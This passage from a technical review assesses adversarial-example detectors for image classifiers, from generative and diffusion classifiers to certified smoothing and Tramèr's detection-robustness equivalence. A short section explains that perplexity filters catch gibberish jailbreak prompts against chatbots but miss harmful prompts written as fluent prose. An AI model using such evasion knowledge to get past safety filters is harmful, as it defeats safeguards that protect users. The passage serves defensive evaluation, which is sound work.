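All of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested GBZ and GBY on MNIST with a version of PGD designed both to fool the classifier and to keep the logit detector's statistic below its threshold. A weight controls the balance between these two goals. At a weight of zero, the attack accounts for the classifier's random sampling of latent vectors but not for the detector. The table gives the results for GBZ at an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, with the share of undetected errors added.

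| Weight on the detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

(The detection rates must be shares of the successful attacks, not of all images. In the first row only 64.5 percent of the images were misclassified, so the detector couldn't have caught 90.7 percent of all images as successful attacks.)

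Li and colleagues point out that accuracy rises whenever detection falls, and they take this as a sign that an adversary "cannot break both the classifier and detector working in tandem". The trade-off does exist, since at a weight of 10 the attack mostly evades the detector by failing to fool the classifier. But someone who relies on the system needs to know how often it accepts a wrong label, and that rate rises from 6 percent of altered digits to 22 percent before it falls again. The 22 percent is a lower limit on how often the attack can fool both parts, because different digits may succeed at different weights.

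The figures for GBY are similar, at 6, 16, 22 and 6 percent. The accuracy and detection rate behind the third figure, 71.2 and 22.4 percent, are identical to GBZ's, which may be a copying error in the paper. Marginal detection did worse in the corresponding test at a weight of 0.1. GBZ had an accuracy of 47.9 percent and a detection rate of 36.5 percent, so 33 percent of all altered digits were misclassified and accepted. Divergence detection did better in its own version of the test, with about 5 percent misclassified and accepted.

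Even on MNIST, where the density works best, the results against detector-aware attacks are much weaker than the conclusion suggests. Still, GBZ with logit detection rejected or correctly classified most of the altered digits, and an undefended network would have done far worse.

On the CIFAR subset, the trade-off nearly disappeared. When the attack targeted logit detection at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, Li and colleagues report detection rates of around 6 percent for GBZ and 1 percent for GBY in the text, but 7.8 and 1.8 percent in the full results. GBZ's detection rate was 45.1 percent when the attack ignored the detector, so targeting it cut detection by 37.3 percentage points, while accuracy rose only from 57 to 58.5 percent. In the full results, 38 percent of all altered photographs fooled both the classifier and the detector for GBZ, and 70 percent did for GBY. This is hard to reconcile with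 the idea that the classifier and detector can't fail together.

The outcome hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the weight from 0.1 to 10,000. They conjecture that the attack found the same "hole" every time, a region near the model's normal images where the model gives a high density to images that it labels wrongly. They add that the model's distribution of normal images may approximate the real one poorly, again because of the squared-error likelihood. GBY's detection rate of under 2 percent fits this explanation, since the detector flags 5 percent of clean photographs. The model gave most of the altered images typical densities. The explanation implies that on photographs the density was wrong in the places an adversary would look for.

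### An independent check and the noise in the scores

Li and colleagues had also considered whether their classifiers seemed robust only because their gradients made the attacks fail, a problem known as gradient masking. They tried attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients, and these were less successful than the gradient-based ones. On a sample of MNIST digits at an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, GBZ kept 79.0 percent accuracy against one such attack, compared with 29.7 percent under PGD. They concluded that gradient masking was an unlikely explanation. The check was sensible, but it covered only the attacks they had thought to try.

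Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-evaluated GBZ with divergence detection and defeated the combination on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose divergence detection because it had performed best, and did not report results for marginal or logit detection. Their result is therefore evidence against the system as a defence more than against using the generative class score to detect adversarial examples. The main evidence on that use is still Li and colleagues' own detector-aware test.

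Tramèr and colleagues also found that when they ran the classifier many times on the same unaltered test image, it misclassified the image 5 to 10 percent of the time. The classifier draws new random latent vectors on every run, so its estimates of the class scores vary, sometimes enough that the wrong class scores highest.

This is a little hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' clean accuracy of 97.45 percent for GBZ on MNIST. If every digit had a 5 percent chance of a wrong label, accuracy could not exceed 95 percent. Perhaps the range applies to only some of the images, or the released model differed slightly from the one in the paper.

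We can still estimate roughly how noisy the scores would have to be. Suppose only two classes are in contention and the error in the gap between their scores is normally distributed. The order would flip in 5 to 10 percent of runs if the standard deviation of that error were about 60 to 80 percent of the true gap. A single run would then be a poor guide to the size of the gap.

The noise affects the log-odds more than it affects detection by density. The classifier samples separate latent vectors for each class, so the errors in two class scores don't cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Marginal and logit detection use the overall level of the scores, which varies so much between images that an error of a few nats will rarely move an image across the threshold. Training constrains the deep Bayes classifier's offset, but sampling makes its log-odds noisy, whereas training an ordinary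 classifier constrains its log-odds but not its offset.

Tramèr and colleagues note that drawing more latent vectors reduces the problem but slows classification. If the errors behave like those of an ordinary average, ten times as many samples would shrink them by a factor of about three, and each MNIST digit would need 1,000 decoder passes instead of 100. The extra samples would bring the estimate closer to the model's own $\log p(x, y)$, but they would not fix the mismatch between the model and the distribution of real images, which was the trouble with the aeroplanes and frogs.

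## Later generative classifiers and what their likelihoods detect

Li and colleagues explained their poor results on photographs by saying that the method needs a good generative model. Generative models have improved enormously since 2019, so we can check whether better ones make the detection argument work. A classifier can use its class scores in two ways. It can choose a label using only the differences between the scores, or it can compare their level with a threshold to decide whether the input is normal. Li and colleagues' argument for detection relies on the level, while most of the later successes rely on the differences.

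### Searching for the best explanation

The deep Bayes classifier depends on an encoder to propose latent vectors, and a poor encoder makes its scores too low. In 2019, Schott and colleagues published an MNIST classifier that has a separate variational autoencoder for each class, as Dong, Liu and colleagues describe in *API-Net* (2020). It avoids the encoder problem by searching at test time for the single latent vector that best explains the image, so its class score is roughly $\max_z \log p(x, z, y)$.

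The search removes the random sampling that made GBZ's labels vary from run to run, but it scores each class by its single best latent vector instead of integrating over all of them. Suppose the best latent vectors for two classes explain an image equally well, but one class has a range of such vectors ten times as large. Its true score is higher by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, but the search scores the two classes equally.

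The per-class design was more robust than discriminative networks on MNIST, according to the review of earlier work in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025). It had the same trouble with photographs as the deep Bayes classifier. Wang (2020) writes in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* that fully generative classifiers of this period had satisfactory accuracy only on MNIST.

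API-Net also searches, but its latent variable $z$ is the image as it was before anyone altered it. The model assumes that $z = x + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small "anti-perturbation" that cancels the adversarial change. Dong and colleagues derive the bound

$$\log p(x, y) \ge \log p(x) + F + \max_{\Delta} \log p(y \mid x + \Delta)$$

where $F$ doesn't depend on the class. (Strictly, dropping the sum over $z$ in this way is safe only if images come from a finite set, where a sum of probabilities is at least as large as its largest term.) The first two terms are the same for every class, so they cancel in the softmax and API-Net never computes them. What remains is an ordinary network's log-probability for the class, maximised over small changes to the image. So API-Net is generative in its derivation, but its score contains no estimate of $\log p(x)$ and can't show that an input is improbable.

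API-Net improved robustness. On CIFAR-10 with an $\epsilon$ of 8 brightness steps out of 255, it had 63.1 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.5 percent for standard adversarial training. Under a stronger version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 54.6 and 46.7 percent. Because API-Net also uses adversarial training, the comparison shows the benefit of adding the search, not of replacing a discriminative network with a generative one.

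### Densities over an existing classifier's logits

Wang's method, SDIM-logit, does use the level of a class score. It takes a trained discriminative classifier, leaves its weights alone, and feeds its logits to a small second network that turns them into a new list of numbers, $r$. Each class has a Gaussian density over $r$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu_y$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the class score is

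$$\log p(r \mid y) = -\frac{1}{2}(r - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r - \mu_y) + \text{constant}$$

The product on the right is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $r$ is from the class centre in units of the spread in each direction. The classifier rejects an input if its highest class score is below the 1st or 2nd percentile for correctly classified training images of that class.

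The second network adds about 12,000 parameters to a classifier with 21 million, and training it for ResNet-18 took about 15 minutes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 95.2 to 95.0 percent. With the 1st-percentile threshold, the detector rejected 4.1 percent of clean test images rather than about 1 percent, probably because the original network fits its training images better than new ones. It also rejected 98.4 percent of SVHN house numbers, images to which density models of the pixels often assign higher likelihoods than to their own training images.

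Wang tested the detector on PGD examples with $\epsilon$ between 4 and 8 brightness steps and found that rejection rates rose with $\epsilon$. GBZ was also weakest against small changes. Wang reports no test against attacks designed to evade the detector and no comparison with a threshold on the top class probability, so we can't tell how much the density improved detection over using the original classifier's confidence alone.

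The score is also narrower than $\log p(x, y)$ because it measures only how normal the logits are for one particular network, including whatever common offset its training produced. An altered cat image whose logits match those of a typical dog image gets a typical dog's score. The training loss also pushes down the scores of wrong classes, so the Gaussians aren't simply fitted to the data.

Invertible networks model a density over the images themselves. Later ones weighted the classification term more heavily, as Fetaya and colleagues had done with Glow. Chen, Inouye and Gao say that these networks, which include the ImageNet classifier with the two-sided typicality test, are about as accurate as discriminative networks and can detect unfamiliar inputs.

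### From denoising error to a class score

Diffusion models are the strongest test of the argument because they generate far better images than the variational autoencoders of 2019. The following derivation of a class score from a diffusion model comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes an image $x$, chooses a noise level $t$, and produces the noisy image

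$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise (not the limit on an adversarial change), $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the image remains and $\sigma_t$ how much noise there is. A network receives $x_t$, the noise level and a class $y$, and outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ of the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that guess.

To generate a picture of class $y$, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in $T$ small random steps. This procedure defines a density $p(x \mid y)$, but computing it exactly would mean integrating over every sequence of intermediate images. As with a variational autoencoder, there is a lower bound that is easier to compute:

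1. The noisy images $x_1, \dots, x_T$ serve as latent variables. The encoder is just the fixed rule for adding noise, so there is no trained encoder that could fail.
2. Apart from small terms, the bound is minus a sum of KL divergences, one per step. Each compares the model's denoising step with the ideal step for someone who knows $x$.
3. Both steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so each divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means.
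4. The means differ only because the network's guess of the noise is wrong. Each divergence is therefore a weight $w_t$ times the squared error of that guess.

The result is

$$\log p(x \mid y) \ge -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\left[ w_t \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \right] + C$$

where $C$ is small enough to ignore. With equally common classes, the classifier uses minus the weighted error as the logit for class $y$. If the network is told that a noisy photograph of a cat shows a cat, it should remove the noise slightly better than if it is told "dog". Weighted errors of 98, 100 and 101 for three classes give logits of −98, −100 and −101.

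Chen and colleagues assume that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is close to zero for every class. An equal gap for every class would be enough for classification, because it cancels in the softmax. But a gap that varies from image to image still affects a detector that thresholds the level of the estimated log-likelihood, even if the gap is the same for all classes of one image.

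### How far the score is from a log-likelihood

The weights $w_t$ in the bound come from its derivation, but most researchers train diffusion models with other weights because these produce better pictures. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, a follow-up by much the same group, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested several sets of weights with one trained model on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

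| Weights in the class score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weights used in training | 94.9% |
| Equal weights | 85.8% |
| The weights that give the likelihood bound | 44.5% |

The only version of the score that bounds $\log p(x \mid y)$ was by far the worst classifier. Its weights are far larger at the lowest noise levels, where the task is to restore fine pixel detail and knowing the class probably helps very little. Fetaya and colleagues similarly observed that the label accounts for a tiny part of the likelihood. The best diffusion classifier is accurate because it gives less weight to the detail that makes up most of the density.

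Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, note the same problem with the true bound for diffusion models and report something similar for another kind of generative model. A score close to the training objective seems to classify better than one closer to the likelihood.

The 2024 version of the score also divides the summed errors by the number of pixel values and the number of noise levels, which acts like a very high temperature. For CIFAR-10, dividing by the 3,072 pixel values alone would shrink a gap of 3,072 nats to 1. The scores then don't estimate log-densities in the original units, and the differences between them don't estimate log-odds.

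### Robustness of diffusion classifiers

The 2023 paper also introduces likelihood maximisation, which adjusts the image before classification. The adjustment changes each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps. It lowers the denoising error of a model that isn't given a class label, which should raise $p(x)$. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, first unaltered and then under three kinds of attack. The last kind moves parts of the image slightly instead of changing their brightness.

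| Classifier | Clean | Maximum norm 8/255 | Euclidean norm 0.5 | Small shifts in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| SBGC (likelihood by integration) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |

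These are impressive results for a model trained without adversarial examples. With only 512 images, the margin of error on 75.7 percent is about 4 points, so the lead over adversarial training in the second column is less certain than the much larger differences elsewhere. The plain diffusion classifier's accuracy under position shifts equals its clean accuracy, which could mean this attack isn't well suited to the classifier.

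The SBGC row does not fit well with the view that likelihood makes a classifier robust. SBGC uses a related model but computes $\log p(x \mid y)$ by integration, so in principle its score is closer to a true log-likelihood than the denoising error is. It was more accurate than the diffusion classifier on clean images but had no robustness.

Another experiment suggests that training matters more than the formula for the logits. Chen and colleagues modified the diffusion network to predict the noise for all ten classes at once, then trained it with cross-entropy instead of the usual denoising loss. Its test accuracy was 82.5 percent, but its robustness was zero and the images it generated looked like noise. The formula for the logits was the same, but the new loss didn't require the network to learn what images look like.

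They also worked out how an ideal diffusion classifier would compute its logits. The logit for a class depends on how far the input is from real examples of that class, and the classifier had 100 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. But this model has the lowest possible denoising error on the test images as well as the training images, so it has in effect memorised the test set with its labels. Adversarial examples stay close to their originals, so such a model would be hard to fool. The result shows that a perfect fit to the test images would be enough for robustness, but not that a good model of new images would be.

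The trained model fell short of the ideal one because its denoising errors on adversarial examples were much larger. Chen and colleagues attributed this either to an inaccurate density or to a large gap between the bound and the likelihood, and introduced likelihood maximisation to reduce both problems. It isn't clear that this is why the method works. They also tested a version that fed the adjusted image to an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy in the maximum norm was 2.3 percent when the adjustment used every noise level at each step, and 71.7 percent when it used a single random noise level. If the benefit came from reaching a higher likelihood, we would expect the more careful adjustment, with every noise level, to do better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness smooths out the places where adversarial examples occur.

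Randomness also makes a defence hard to test, so Chen and colleagues checked that the gradients available to an adversary were stable. In a simplified version of their system, attacks with exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same results. These checks are reassuring, but Chen and colleagues were testing their own system, and related defences have lost much of their apparent strength under closer testing. They reduced the accuracy of DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean up images for an ordinary classifier, from 71.3 to 44.5 percent. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a figure of 16.8 percent for diffusion-based cleaning when the evaluation controls for randomness.

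None of this tests Li and colleagues' detection rules. Chen and colleagues state that their method has no adversarial example detector. The classifier uses differences between class scores, and likelihood maximisation uses the direction in which $p(x)$ increases, but neither compares the value of $p(x)$ itself with a threshold.

### Certified accuracy

The 2024 follow-up replaces some of this experimental evidence with proof. For each image, a certified classifier gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the predicted label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

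The method is randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If $p_A$ is the share of votes for the winning class and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up, the certified Euclidean radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. (In practice, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates from a finite number of votes.) With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

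Ordinary classifiers tend to do poorly on such noisy copies, but diffusion models are trained on noisy images, so Chen and colleagues derived class scores for images that already contain noise. Their better version first estimates the clean image, then measures how well the model recovers that estimate from still noisier copies when given each class label. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 82.2 percent at a radius of 0.25, 70.7 percent at 0.5 and 54.5 percent at 0.75. A radius of 0.5 covers changes as large, in Euclidean distance, as shifting every pixel value by a little over two brightness steps. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 38.3 percent at a radius of 0.5.

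They also proved a bound for the plain diffusion classifier without smoothing, but the bound can't certify a radius above 0.39. With the usual weights, the average certified radius was only 0.0002. Setting the weights of the lower noise levels to zero raised the average to 0.156.

Certifying one ImageNet image would have taken about 35 days on a single graphics card, and a method that discards unlikely classes early reduced this to about 28 hours. Using the same noisy copies for every class also saved computation, because much of the random error cancels when the classifier compares two scores, which does not happen in the deep Bayes classifier. Sharing the noise makes the log-odds more precise, but not the absolute level of the scores.

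A smoothing certificate doesn't depend on what the class scores mean, because smoothing counts votes and works with any classifier that handles noise well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims newer records on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It uses a diffusion model only to remove the noise, and an ordinary classifier then chooses the label.

Diffusion classifiers haven't displaced adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, as relying on adversarial training. The paper uses diffusion models to improve the training of a discriminative network, which avoids the computation they would require at test time. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that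 most tests of diffusion-based methods use small random subsets of images, while its own evaluation uses whole test sets.

### Image models that predict tokens

Autoregressive models avoid the gap between a bound and the likelihood. They turn an image into a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a finite list, and predict every token from the earlier ones. The class score is then a sum of log-probabilities:

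$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, y)$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th token. One pass through the network computes the whole sum for one class, while a diffusion classifier typically needs 100 to 250 passes. But the sum gives the probability of the tokens, not of the original pixels, and the conversion to tokens can be unstable. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added noise to an image's features, the reconstructed picture was almost indistinguishable from the original, but 69 percent of the tokens changed and the estimated likelihood shifted noticeably. A detector based on the level of this likelihood could therefore flag an image because of a harmless difference that nobody can see. Chen, Inouye and Gao average the likelihood over several slightly noisy versions of the image, which improves classification.

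Sudakov and colleagues instead average the log-likelihood over up to 20 random token orders, which they can do because their model can predict the parts of an image in any order. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for the larger versions of four models, with and without moderate Gaussian noise.

| Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (discriminative) | 82.7% | 50.0% |
| DiT (diffusion) | 77.2% | 50.5% |
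| A-VARC+ (Chen, Inouye and Gao) | 71.9% | 5.1% |
| Random token orders (Sudakov and colleagues) | 81.3% | 65.2% |

The best generative classifier almost matches a strong discriminative network on clean images, whereas the earlier GFZ struggled to classify small photographs into ten classes. But the two autoregressive models differ by 60 points on noisy images, so an explicit likelihood doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. The comparison covers noise, compression, sketches and other changes not designed to fool the model, so it doesn't measure adversarial robustness. Both classifiers use only differences between class scores.

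### Detectors that use the level of a density

PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a separate density model, PixelCNN, alongside an ordinary classifier. It treats an image's likelihood as evidence of tampering if it is unusually low compared with the training images. It can also move the image towards higher likelihood before classifying it. PixelCNN doesn't use the predicted label, so it can apply only marginal detection. The 2023 diffusion paper lists PixelDefend's cleaning step among defences that adversaries have mostly evaded.

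A diffusion model could replace PixelCNN, with the denoising error as the detector's statistic. Some recent detectors are similar. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a 2023 detector, the expected perturbation score, which adds noise to an input several times and averages the model's score (the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more probable images). In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), a detector based on the size of a video model's denoising predictions separated clean from adversarial inputs with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00.

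These statistics depend on the model's behavior around an input, either in addition to or instead of the input's density. That may be an advantage, because diffusion model likelihoods still have familiar weaknesses. *One Stone, Two Birds* warns that even powerful diffusion models may estimate densities inaccurately. *EigenScore* (2025) found that neither the likelihood nor the size of the score separated the model's normal images from CIFAR-100, though it tested unfamiliar images, not adversarial ones.

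### The likelihood of a prompt

Language models provide the same kind of statistic for text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole prompt is a product that we can compute exactly. Longer prompts have lower probabilities, so filters usually use perplexity, which corrects for length:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})\right)$$

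If a model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/20, the prompt's perplexity is 20, and if the probability is 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. A filter that flags prompts with high perplexity is doing marginal detection, with the log-probability divided by the number of tokens.

In 2023, researchers began to test such filters on prompts meant to make chatbots ignore their safety training. Some automated methods produce strings of word fragments and punctuation that look like gibberish. These have a much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so even a simple threshold can catch them. But perplexity measures only how predictable the text is, so the threshold misses harmful prompts that read like normal text and can flag harmless prompts with unusual content, such as computer code or a list of serial numbers.

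## What detection demands of any score, meaningful or not

Perplexity has an exact meaning, yet a perplexity filter accepts harmful prompts written in ordinary prose. So whether a score means something and whether it detects adversarial inputs are separate questions, although Li and colleagues infer one from the other.

We call a score meaningful if the data determine its value and a formula relates that value to a probability or density. We say it detects adversarial examples if a threshold on it catches most successful ones at a tolerable false-positive rate, even when the adversary knows about the detector. A score can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

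| Meaning? | Detects? | What would count as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An accurate log-density that is low for every mislabelled image an adversary can make. Generative class scores for MNIST digits come closest, but only for large changes. |
| Yes | No | Log-odds under random noise, which looked excellent until detector-aware tests, or an accurate log-density that an adversary can keep high. |
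| No | Yes | An arbitrary number that every successful attack disturbs. The "manhole cover" logit would qualify if no attack could leave it alone. |
| No | No | The average logit after plain gradient descent, which is close to zero for every image. |

A meaningful score can still fail to detect adversarial examples, because meaning and detection depend on different inputs. Training gives a score its meaning by minimising an average loss over the data distribution, and adversarial examples contribute almost nothing to that average. Detection depends on the worst input an adversary can reach. Li and colleagues connect the two by assuming an accurate density, but Fetaya and colleagues' theorem shows that accuracy on average isn't enough for detection.

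Features that people can interpret don't guarantee detection either. AmI, a detector from 2018, used explanations of a network's predictions to find altered images. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) presents adversarial examples that AmI misses. It also reports that AmI's original test set contained no clean images, so the test could not reveal false positives.

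### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to every detector, whatever its score means. Call a system reliable on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts the clean image with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. We can turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

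1. Run the system on the input, which an adversary may have moved by up to $\epsilon/2$. If the system accepts the input, output its label.
2. If the system rejects the input, search all points within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts, and output that point's label.

The search always succeeds, because the system accepts the original image, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the input. The search may find a different point first, but that point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the input, so by the triangle inequality it is within $\epsilon$ of the original. The system gives the right label to everything it accepts within that distance, so the output is correct.

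So if a detector is reliable on 80 percent of images at $\epsilon$, the new classifier is right on at least 80 percent of them under any attack up to $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect $n$ errors can correct $n/2$.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, we can build a detector that rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of a point the classifier labels differently. Suppose an adversary moves an image by $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then every point within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image has that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and the original. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, where the classifier is right by assumption, so this is a contradiction. The detector does produce false positives, because it also rejects every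 clean image that has a differently labelled point within $\epsilon/2$.

### What strong detection results imply

Most papers report error rates instead of the share of images on which their system is reliable. Tramèr gets a lower limit on that share by adding up the ways a system can fail:

$$\text{reliable share} \ge 1 - (\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error})$$

A detector with a 95 percent detection rate has a 5 percent miss rate. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of clean images, and the classifier it protects gets 5 percent of clean images wrong, these errors affect at most 15 percent of images, so the pair is reliable on at least 85 percent. If these figures held against every attack on CIFAR-10 within 8 brightness steps out of 255, they would imply a classifier with 85 percent accuracy against attacks within 4 steps. The best such accuracy Tramèr could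 cite was about 79 percent, so even a detection result that looks ordinary can imply a record in robust classification. An AUROC alone does not give a lower bound like this on accuracy.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The table shows four of the detectors on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Limit $\epsilon$ | Implied reliable share at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
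|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | 1.7 (Euclidean) | 90% | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 (maximum) | 66% | 79% |
| Li and colleagues | 26/255 (maximum) | 80% | 44% |

Li and colleagues' 80 percent probably comes from their classifiers over VGG16 features at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, or 25.5 brightness steps. If so, their own results show that it is not a worst-case figure. GBZ over those features mislabelled and accepted 31 percent of altered photographs at an $\epsilon$ of only 0.01, so it was reliable on at most about 69 percent of images at the larger limit. Li and colleagues never claimed that these detection rates would hold against every attack. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as if they were worst-case, and most of the 14 papers tested little besides fixed attacks.

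Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector implied nothing implausible, but a later evaluation reduced its detection rate to practically zero.

Failing this test also doesn't prove that a detector's results are wrong, because the implied classifier may be too slow to run. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4 brightness steps either way, there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates to search, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find one the detector accepts. Tramèr doubts that slow robust classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, because adversarially trained networks already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computation. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did. This is a reasonable argument from experience,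 but it isn't part of the theorem.

Results for detectors and classifiers with proven guarantees fit the theory well. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39 percent certified accuracy within 4 brightness steps and a detector with 37 percent within 8. At twice those limits, the classifier has 33 percent within 8 steps and the detector has 32 percent within 16.

The proof also works only for distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts adjacent altered pixels, doesn't. The equivalence also assumes that training ends before the test inputs arrive. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs first. In theory, letting such a learner reject inputs triples the size of the changes it can tolerate, although their construction may fail to find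 a suitable classifier. Their practical version was reliable on 73.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 8 brightness steps, compared with 66.6 percent for the best earlier result they cite.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Now suppose that a detector really does catch 95 percent of adversarial examples at a 5 percent false-positive rate, and that one input in a thousand is adversarial. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial is

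$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

A better detection rate barely helps, but a lower false-positive rate helps a great deal.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flagged inputs that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 41% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that monitors computers for break-ins. In its example, 20 out of a million daily log records come from intrusions. Even if the software catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are false. Axelsson expected that staff would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

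*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most published security evaluations of AI agents omit false-positive rates, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Its example of an impractical defence stops 95 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 40 percent of legitimate behaviour. If one action in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be real.

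### What a known meaning can still offer

Knowing what a score means might still make a detector easier to build or repair. For example, designers might be able to set its threshold without adversarial examples. Li and colleagues' thresholds need only clean images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead trains its detector on adversarial examples. In one experiment, the detector is trained only on PGD examples and then tested on four other attacks.

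But a threshold set on clean data doesn't require a meaningful score. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a statistic that nobody would mistake for a probability. It combines two measurements:

- how badly small networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct a classifier's earlier features from its last ones
- how much the classifier's output changes, relative to its features, when the image undergoes a slight transformation

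The threshold is set by scoring $n$ clean images, sorting the scores from lowest to highest and taking the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the desired false-positive rate. With 999 images and a 5 percent rate, the threshold is the 950th score. A new clean image from the same source then exceeds it at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the score measures.

You can't tell from clean data whether adversarial examples will score unusually high or unusually low. The meaning of a score could help, since a low density should be suspicious, but some generative models give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than normal ones. Li and colleagues knew this and suggested in a footnote that a detector could also reject inputs with an unusually high density, but they left the idea to future work. Yun and colleagues don't have to choose a direction, because they convert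 each measurement to a position on a standard bell curve of clean scores and add the squares, so extreme values on either side raise the final score.

Another possible benefit is that designers can trace a failure to a false assumption. Li and colleagues, for example, blamed the squared-error likelihood for their failures on photographs and switched to VGG16 features. Detection then improved, which is some evidence that the diagnosis was useful. But the switch replaced the whole representation of the image, so the improvement doesn't isolate the likelihood as the cause.

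A score with no probabilistic meaning can also rest on a testable assumption. Yun and colleagues assume that an adversarial change grows abnormally at a few steps between a network's layers. They compared clean images with altered copies in 12 combinations of dataset and network. On average, the growth exceeded its normal range for 88 percent of adversarial images and 4 percent of harmlessly transformed ones. The 12 percent of adversarial images that don't fit the assumption are an obvious place to look for missed detections. None of these papers tests whether a meaningful score is easier to calibrate or repair than a meaningless one under the same conditions, so both benefits are plausible but undemonstrated.

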